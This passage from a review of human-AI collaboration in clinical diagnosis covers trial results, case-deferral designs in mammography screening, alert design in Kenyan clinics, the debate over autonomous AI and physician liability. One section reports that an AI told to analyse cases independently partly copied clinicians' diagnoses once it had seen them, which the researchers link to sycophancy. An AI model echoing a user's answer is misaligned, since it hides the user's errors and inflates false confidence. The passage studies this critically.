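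These percentages are shares of the points available, not of patients diagnosed correctly. Graders awarded up to 19 points per case: 3 for plausible diagnoses, 12 for the findings that support and oppose them, 2 for the final diagnosis and 2 for the next steps. Someone who got every diagnosis and next step right but listed no findings would score 7 out of 19, or 37 percent. A language model can easily produce long lists of findings, while a doctor with six cases to finish in an hour may not write them out, so the scores may exaggerate how much better the AI was at the decisions that affect patients.

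Everett and colleagues therefore also looked at the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these than those who gave their own first, whereas the 3-point difference in total scores could be due to chance. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding about simultaneous review. Among clinicians who answered first, the four-point score rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. They had already earned all four points in 61 of their 146 cases, so they improved in about 60 percent of the cases where improvement was possible. That is much higher than the dermatologists' 10 percent, although the two figures measure different things.

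Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over the earlier trial, since the model alone did about equally well in both. But nobody randomly assigned physicians to the old system or the new one. Physicians in the later trial also had more experience with generative AI, and only 8 percent were new to it. A simpler explanation is that every participant in the later trial gave the model the whole case. To test the design, researchers would have to compare it with an ordinary chatbot that also receives the whole case.

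### When the AI sees the clinician's answer first

In the group where the clinician went first, participants pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently. In an analysis added after the trial, Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list of five in 3 percent of cases when the AI went first, and in 48 percent when it had already seen the clinician's answers. Complete overlap in the recommended next steps rose from 24 to 52 percent.

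The AI's supposedly independent opinion partly repeated the clinician's. The researchers connect this with sycophancy and report that the clinician's answers sometimes influenced the model even when it had explicit instructions to disregard them. The sample is small, and the AI's list is long enough that it could add the clinician's three diagnoses at the bottom and still rank its own first, which would do less harm than changing its opinion.

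An AI's agreement with a doctor is weaker evidence that she is right if the AI sometimes copies her diagnosis. Suppose a doctor is 60 percent sure that a patient has pneumonia. Working independently, the AI would diagnose pneumonia in 80 percent of patients who have it and 10 percent of those who do not. If it agrees with her, Bayes' rule raises the probability from 60 to 92 percent. If the AI instead sees her diagnosis first and adopts it in half the cases where it would have disagreed, it will agree with her in 90 percent of patients who have pneumonia and 55 percent of those who do not. Its agreement then raises the probability only to 71 percent. A doctor who does not know that the AI sometimes copies her will be much surer than she should be.

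In this example, copying halves how often the AI disagrees with the clinician, whether she is right or wrong. Each disagreement is therefore as informative as before, but when she is wrong, she loses half the warnings she would otherwise have received. Telling the model to be independent is evidently not enough, so a developer could run the AI on the case before it receives the clinician's opinion and store the answer. The clinician could still answer first, and the AI could still compare the two opinions afterwards.

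During the discussion, an AI has to concede when an objection is correct. One participant pointed out that the case did not mention a fever, which the AI had included in its analysis. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual fever threshold of 100.4°F, and the AI rightly agreed and corrected itself. A sycophantic system would have done the same, so telling the two apart would require a test in which clinicians also raise mistaken objections.

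### A radiologist's opinion as advice to the AI

In most experiments, the clinician decides and the AI advises. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) also tested the reverse. Radiologists often give patients an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent that makes some tumours show up brightly on an MRI scan. Some patients are better off without it, for example because they have kidney disease. The task was to predict, from scans taken before the injection, whether any tumour would light up after it.

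Eleven consultant radiologists from six London hospitals, with 5 to 20 years of experience, each judged 100 cases twice within a week, first alone and then with the AI's prediction. Half of each radiologist's cases contained tumour that would light up. The researchers had trained the AI, an image-analysis model, on data from 9,980 other patients.

The researchers tested the AI with a radiologist's support by using a formula to combine the AI's prediction with the radiologist's recorded answer and confidence, mainly when the AI was unsure. The two did not work together. The researchers chose the formula's settings on some cases and tested them on others. The measure in the table is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases with and without tumour that lights up.

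| Who decides | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.8% |
| Radiologist, with the AI's prediction | 74.3% |
| AI alone | 82.4% |
| AI, with the radiologist's opinion | 84.1% |

The second and fourth rows both combine a radiologist's opinion with the AI's, but they differ by almost ten points. The radiologists gave their own impressions too much weight, while the formula used their opinions only where the AI needed help. This fits the claim by Berger and colleagues that a formula can combine the two opinions well.

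The evidence that the radiologists helped the AI is weaker. The AI's accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, and the 95 percent intervals overlap heavily (77.4 to 87.4 percent without the radiologists and 79.1 to 89.1 with them), so the gain could be due to chance. In 1,000 cases, half with tumours that light up, adding a radiologist's opinion would lead the AI to raise about 26 fewer false alarms but miss about 5 more of these tumours. If missing one is more than about five times as bad as the needless injection a false alarm causes, the radiologists' opinions made the AI worse.

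The effect of the radiologists' opinions on the AI's confidence may be more useful. Without them, the AI rated its confidence on a ten-point scale at an average of 9.8 when it was right and 10 when it was wrong, so a doctor could not have used these ratings to find the errors. With them, the average was 8.4 when it was right and 6.7 when it was wrong. These figures need some caution because the paper elsewhere gives the AI's average confidence without the opinions as 8.2, when an overall average should fall between 9.8 and 10. The researchers seem to have used more than one measure.

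With the AI's prediction, the radiologists were also more confident in their right answers and less confident in their wrong ones. Eight of the eleven became more accurate, and two became slightly less accurate. They also took about 31 seconds per case instead of 46. Some of these improvements may come from practice, because the radiologists always judged the cases without the AI first. The researchers chose this order so that nobody would remember the AI's prediction while working alone, but it meant that the radiologists were seeing the scans for the second time when they had the AI's help.

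### The dispute over AI working alone

In August 2026, *JAMA* published an essay by the physician and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that autonomous AI will probably outperform doctors who use AI at five kinds of mental work: taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect it to be ready for some of this work by 2030. Their most controversial claim is that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work is likely to make the results worse.

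Much of the evidence in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) compares AI alone with doctors alone. For example, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Such results could show that AI diagnoses better than doctors, but not that adding a doctor does harm, because these comparisons did not test the two together.

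Emanuel and his co-authors rely on two reviews. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, adding a person to an AI that was better than the person made the results worse. At least 20 of its 106 experiments were in medicine. The review by Liu and colleagues found only that teams of clinicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This weaker result suggests that the doctor's time may be wasted, but not that patients would be better off without her.

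In Southwick's (2026) interview, *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel illustrates his reasoning with an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time. The arithmetic supports him. In 10,000 cases, such an AI makes 10 mistakes. A doctor who is right 90 percent of the time, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would be right in 9 of those 10 cases. She would also disagree with the AI in 999 cases where it is right. Even if she corrected all 9 mistakes, overruling the AI in just 1 percent of those 999 cases would add about 10 new ones, doing more harm than good.

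This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If the nine mistakes would have killed patients and the ten new ones led only to an extra blood test, her involvement would be worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that she keeps overruling the AI at a fixed rate as it improves, when she might learn to do so less. Emanuel and his co-authors doubt that she will, because most studies find that people distrust algorithms even when they know the algorithms are more accurate, and that experts distrust them most. Qazi and colleagues' trial suggests the opposite danger, that a doctor who has learned to accept the AI's advice may also accept its mistakes. Neither kind of doctor is a good safeguard, but one who accepts the AI's advice does little harm when the AI is right.

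The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, disagrees with the conclusion. In June 2026, before the essay appeared, AMA delegates adopted policies that treat AI as a tool to assist doctors, not to make decisions by itself. Days after the essay, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that keeps physicians central to care. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*) that practising medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

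This reply mostly points out that doctors do much besides diagnosis and that patients may want a person to tell them bad news, neither of which shows that a doctor's review makes an AI's diagnosis more accurate. Whyte's objections to the evidence are more relevant. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, an Italian news article, he notes that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that not all of them support the thesis. He also cites February 2026 research in which most patients could not communicate with language models well enough to benefit from the models' knowledge.

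Nearly every comparison in this debate assumes that the AI receives a case a clinician has already prepared. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI that worked "alone" received a written case with the patient's history, examination and laboratory results. A clinician had collected those facts and left out much that did not matter. A patient who types "my chest feels funny" gives the AI far less to work with. Emanuel and his co-authors partly answer this by citing a Google system that took histories better than physicians did, but the consultations were simulated.

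Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, who co-wrote the essay, have financial interests in the outcome. Vinod has invested in OpenAI, and Neal runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI. The AMA represents people whose work is at stake. Other critics have less obvious interests. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim unproven because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine, and *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* urges caution, citing medicine's decades of experience trying to improve the quality of care. The essay criticises Robert Wachter's book for predicting that the best care will come from doctors with AI, but Wachter concedes that the person sometimes makes the result worse.

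Emanuel accepts that AI needs more tests on real patients. He says the main obstacle is that nobody has settled who regulates autonomous AI, who pays for the care it provides and who is liable for its mistakes.

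## Dividing cases and responsibility in medical teams

A hospital can settle some questions about when to rely on an AI system before a doctor opens the case. It might accept the system's confident answers, send only the riskier scans to a second doctor, or show a warning only after the doctor has given her own answer. She then has to decide less often whether to follow the system. But somebody has to set the thresholds, which requires assumptions about how reliable the people and the system are.

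### Accepting the AI's answer or passing the case on

CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, works alongside an AI system that a hospital already has. Learning to defer usually means training the AI system itself, but CoDoC leaves it unchanged. It needs a set of past cases with the AI's confidence score, a clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. From these it learns for which scores the AI's answer is the better one to accept. Here is how such a rule might look for the dermatology clinic, with invented figures:

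| AI's score for "malignant" | AI right | Dermatologists right | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 98% | 95% | Accepts "benign" |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 65% | 82% | Sends the mole to a dermatologist |
| Above 0.7 | 93% | 90% | Accepts "malignant" |

The rule compares the AI's self-trust, measured by its score, with artificial trust, measured by the dermatologists' past accuracy at that score. The clinic sets the cut-offs using its records and its view of how much worse a missed melanoma is than a needless biopsy. If the AI gives a melanoma a score of 0.05, no dermatologist will see it.

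Similar designs have worked in other specialties. In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2019), an AI system gave confident answers about pneumonia for over half of the chest X-rays and passed the rest to a group of radiologists. The combination was more accurate than the radiologists or the AI alone. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) applied the idea to scarring of the liver. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the AI was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing the cases between them with a decision model cut the number that radiologists assessed by 74 to 92 percent.

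### One reader or two

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used an AI system to decide which scans needed a second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, they first looked without the system's marks on suspicious areas and could then view them. The researchers told them to recall women in the top 1 percent of risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

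Designers often try to stop an AI system's opinion from biasing the doctor. Lång and colleagues wanted instead to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected low scores to make radiologists raise fewer false alarms, and high scores to make them miss fewer cancers. These are the results for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| AI risk score | Scans | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
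|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The radiologists did 44 percent less reading than in a control group of the same size and found 244 cancers, compared with 203. But these counts leave out cancers that everyone missed, and a cancer is more likely to be missed when a scan has only one reader. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last screening.

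*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result of a trial of about 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers in return for the reduced workload, so the AI procedure narrowly met their criterion, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) goes further than the data allow. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but differences of that size could be due to chance.

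Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, a statistically significant increase. Most of this increase came from finding more cancers at screening. If both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78 percent. The trial has not shown how many of those extra cancers would ever have caused illness, so it is unclear whether finding them helped the women.

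The trust judgement built into MASAI is mainly the AI's self-trust, since the trial treated a low score as enough assurance to omit the second reader. The trial also used a crude form of artificial trust by letting only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone. The trial's designers set the cut-off at 10. In earlier studies of the same software, 87 to 90 percent of screen-detected cancers had that score.

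### A warning after the radiologist has decided

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, used AI in two ways. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, explain that the software tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the radiologist's list. For the most suspicious ones it stayed silent until the radiologist had read the scan. If she called it normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and she could change her answer or reject the alert. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net. This is how often it came into play among the 260,739 women in the AI group:

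| Step | Scans |
|---|---|
| The AI's score was high enough to trigger an alert | 3,959 |
| A radiologist called the scan normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist changed her answer | 1,077 |
| The woman was recalled | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably a little too strong, because two radiologists read every scan independently and the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists, in turn, found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans that the AI had tagged normal, and recalled 1,905 women to find them. If nobody had read those scans, the programme would have missed 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women a false alarm.

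After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with no increase in recalls. Of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women, 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The adjustment is important because the radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the scans tagged "normal" and switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues tested their correction in several ways and it held up, but a randomised trial would not have needed it. Two of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

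In PRAIM, the AI's self-trust determines whether it produces an assessment, and it produces none for scans with uncertain, mid-range scores. The safety net also reflects a fixed judgement that any radiologist's "normal" deserves a second look when the score is very high. The developers calibrated the thresholds on older German screening data, aiming to tag about 60 percent of scans as normal and to trigger the safety net for 1.5 percent.

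### Interrupting only for serious errors

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinical officers see patients with almost any complaint. They train for three years and then do a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool called AI Consult, which runs in the background while the clinician writes up the visit. Each time she finishes a field such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks the record so far. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell means advice that she can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that she must acknowledge before she continues, but she can keep her decision.

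Here the system judges the clinician, which is a form of artificial trust. It estimates whether she has just made a serious mistake, based on this visit and not on her past record. Penda's staff set the threshold by writing examples of red, yellow and green cases into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs always count as red. At first the tool also showed red for gaps in the patient's history, but this happened so often that clinicians would have had to change the whole way they took notes, so Penda relaxed the rule.

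An earlier version ran only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice. Even so, clinicians may prefer alerts that they can choose to act on. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) showed mock alerts to 11 emergency and intensive-care clinicians in Atlanta, and ten preferred this kind. Their preference is reasonable, since *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* (2024) warns that interruptions, including AI alerts, can lead to errors. An alert has to prevent more mistakes than it causes, so it matters that Penda reserved the pop-up for serious mistakes.

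The study covered 39,849 visits, with about half the clinicians in each clinic randomly assigned to use the tool. Physicians who did not know which visits involved AI rated a sample of the records. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. On follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of patients in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

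The raters saw only the clinicians' notes, and the tool commented on those same notes. It could therefore have improved the ratings by prompting fuller notes, without improving care. Errors in history-taking fell the most, by 32 percent, which is consistent with this. But the raters also found fewer wrong diagnoses and unsuitable medicines, which are harder to attribute to fuller notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

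In the first month, clinicians who saw the tool's red alerts left almost as many unresolved as clinicians whose alerts were hidden. Penda then coached its staff and showed each clinician how her share of visits "left in red" compared with her colleagues'. That share fell. The share of visits that started with a red alert also fell, from 45 to 35 percent, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes, or at least to write notes that didn't trigger an alert. Penda had checked a number of red alerts and found them generally sound. But "left in red" measures agreement with the tool, so a clinician who correctly overrules a mistaken alert scores worse than one who follows it.

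### When the doctor never sees the AI's answer

All of these designs except CoDoC show the doctor something from the AI. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) also considers an arrangement it calls displacement, in which the doctor sees nothing from the AI. One doctor gives an answer, and the AI compares it with its own. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second doctor judges the case without knowing about the disagreement, and her answer is final.

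The researchers compared this with more familiar arrangements in four studies of doctors reading knee MRIs, electrocardiograms (ECGs), spine X-rays and endoscopy videos. The figures are percentages of right answers:

| Arrangement | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |
| Doctor sees the AI's answer with the case | 84 | 82 | – | – |
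| Doctor answers, then sees the AI's answer | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| Displacement | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |

Displacement came out best in three of the four, although on the X-rays its lead over answering first was too small to count. On the ECGs it did badly, and a formula in the paper explains why. If *H* is the doctors' accuracy, *A* is the AI's, and all the errors are independent, displacement is right with probability

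*HA* + (1 − *H*)*AH* + *H*(1 − *A*)*H*.

The first term covers cases in which the first doctor and the AI agree on the right answer. The other two cover disagreements that the second doctor settles correctly. For the knee MRIs, with *H* = 0.76 and *A* = 0.80, the terms add up to 87 percent, as observed. For the ECGs, with *H* = 0.54 and *A* = 0.70, they add up to 64 percent, because a second doctor who is right 54 percent of the time settles disagreements little better than chance.

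Cabitza and colleagues simulated displacement from answers that participants had given alone, so no doctors worked under it. Displacement also has the benefit of a second doctor, which the other arrangements lack. With a third radiologist in place of the AI, the same formula gives 85 percent for the knee MRIs, so most of the gain over a single doctor comes from having more opinions. The AI mainly reduces the doctors' work. It agreed with the first radiologist 68 percent of the time, so displacement takes about 1.3 human readings per case, while calling in a third radiologist whenever two disagree would take about 2.4.

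There is some evidence from a very similar arrangement. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) paired an AI system with one human reader of eye photographs and sent disagreements to arbitration. This greatly reduced human reading, with comparable accuracy in some settings.

### Four zones

No arrangement was best in all of Cabitza and colleagues' studies, so a hospital needs a way to choose. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose sorting tasks into four zones by the relative accuracy of the clinician and the AI, and by whether they make different errors. The table combines these two criteria, and the suggested arrangements follow from the earlier arithmetic on shared errors.

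| | They make different errors | They make mostly the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI more accurate | The AI decides most cases, and people get those where they are likely to be better | A doctor's check costs time and catches little |
| Clinician more accurate | The clinician decides, and the AI warns her about likely mistakes | The AI's opinion adds little, though it may save time on easy cases |

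Tasks within one specialty can fall into different zones, as early scarring and cirrhosis did in the liver study. A task can also move to another zone when the hospital buys a new model or loses an experienced doctor.

To find out which zone a task is in, the hospital needs independent answers from its clinicians and the AI system on the same cases. Penda could collect these because AI Consult ran in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access to the tool, recording the alerts it would have given without showing them. A hospital could do the same for a few months before it lets an AI system influence anyone, and again after each major update.

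### Noticing a tired colleague or an unfamiliar scanner

These arrangements don't account for changes in a doctor's reliability during a shift. A MASAI scan with a score of 6 gets one reader whether the radiologist is fresh or at the end of a night shift. Yet in Elsevier's *Clinician of the Future 2026* survey, as Business Standard reports, nearly two in five clinicians said that exhaustion had impaired their ability to treat patients effectively. Someone who works beside an exhausted radiologist may notice that she is slow to answer or has asked the same question twice. The software has no information about her tiredness unless the hospital provides it, for example by entering how long she has been on duty. The hospital could then have a second reader check her low-risk scans after her eighth hour.

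It is harder for one person to notice when an AI system is working outside its range. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system on older scans from five British screening services, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed resetting. Suppose a new scanner doubles the rate at which PRAIM's safety net triggers, from 1.5 to 3 percent. A radiologist who reads 100 scans in a day would expect three triggers instead of one or two, and could easily put the difference down to chance. A department that pools 2,000 scans would find about 60 instead of 30. So the department or the vendor has to monitor the totals, as Vara did during PRAIM. They can still overlook a fault that makes the system miss cancers without changing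 the number of alerts.

A safe default helps when the AI cannot score a case. In MASAI, the AI failed to score 306 scans, and the protocol sent such scans to standard reading by two radiologists. This only works when the software shows that it has failed. If it gives an unfamiliar scan a confident score of 2, the scan will go to a single reader, like any other scan with that score.

Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, want medical teams to practise for these situations. Hospitals already use simulated emergencies to train staff to work together, and an AI system would join these exercises as a team member. The instructor would first brief everyone on its role and known limits. The system would sometimes be wrong during the exercise, so the team could practise overruling it without risk to patients. Afterwards they would discuss how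 they had responded to its bad advice and whether they had used its good advice. The simulated system should have the same delays, expressions of doubt and faults as real clinical software, because trainees would learn little from an unusually helpful one. Shaikh and Eppich also want trainees to practise asking the system for information, since people tend to keep their exchanges with an AI teammate short and may never ask for what it has.

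Nobody has yet shown that such training improves care. The usual scoring sheets for teamwork in operating theatres and emergencies were made for human teams and do not record whether someone was right to overrule an AI system. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had trained in using AI and still did worse when given faulty advice. If the AI is wrong in every exercise, trainees will learn to overrule it, even though it may be wrong in only one case in fifty on the ward. In some scenarios, the AI should be right and the senior doctor wrong, and a nurse should have to decide whether to speak up.

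### Who answers for a mistake

The doctor usually remains responsible for the result, whoever sets the thresholds. In MASAI, the radiologist made the final decision to recall, and Lång and colleagues note that this also met established legal requirements. Penda's clinicians likewise made all final decisions. The public seems to agree. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, an Axios article (Bettelheim, 2026), describes Johns Hopkins research in which people consistently held physicians more liable than the AI vendor, the health system or the regulator.

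Michael Bernstein of Brown University and others ran mock trials, published in *NEJM AI*, in which jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, with serious harm to the patient. When an AI system had flagged the condition and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9 percent of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7 percent in the lung cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had also missed the condition. Telling jurors how often the AI makes errors also reduced the share who ruled against the radiologist. The cases were simulated, and American courts have set few precedents on how the use of AI affects a radiologist's liability.

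A doctor who expects such verdicts has a reason to follow the AI that has nothing to do with its accuracy. In the earlier example, a missed cancer was ten times as bad as a needless biopsy, so a biopsy was worthwhile above a probability of 1/11, or about 9 percent. Let *L* be the extra cost to the doctor herself of missing a cancer, on the same scale. A doctor who counts that cost will do the biopsy when the probability of cancer is above

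1/(11 + *L*).

Suppose *L* is 10 if the AI flagged the mole, because a lawsuit would be hard for her to win, and 2 if the AI also called it benign. Her threshold for a biopsy is then 4.8 percent after a flag and 7.7 percent otherwise. Take two patients who each have a 6 percent chance of cancer after she has considered all the evidence, including the AI's opinion. Neither should have a biopsy, but she will do one on the patient whose mole the AI flagged and send the other home, because she counts the AI's label both as evidence and as legal protection. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans and tests that patients do not need.

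The effect could undo some of the benefit of a well-designed workflow. PRAIM's safety net found more cancers without raising the recall rate, partly because radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. Each rejection leaves a record that the software flagged the scan and the radiologist overruled it. If radiologists accepted every alert to be safe, up to 1,156 more scans would need a joint review, and it is not yet known how many of those women had cancer. It would also help jurors to know that only about 9 percent of the alerts shown led to a diagnosis. Without that figure, a rejected alert looks like plain negligence to jurors who see only the one case that comes to court.

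Bernstein and his colleagues found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, if she has the time. The American Medical Association wants new laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI product harms a patient, and to make AI companies carry insurance and publish how well their products perform. Shifting some of the liability to the vendor makes sense where the vendor chose the threshold that determined what the doctor saw. But a vendor that had to pay for every missed cancer would have reason to lower the threshold and flag far more scans, and a doctor with no liability would have less reason to look at them carefully.

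Doctors may already be using AI without much trust in it. Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026. Business Standard reports that 49 percent used AI at work and 37 percent called AI tools trustworthy, a share that ranged from 19 percent in the United States to 54 percent in Japan. Much of the use was for tasks such as searching the medical literature, where clinicians can check the result, so the survey does not show that they follow advice they distrust. A general question about trust also hides differences between tasks. Of the 57 clinicians in Darla and colleagues' survey, 75 percent would trust AI with a stable patient and 44 percent with a critically ill one.
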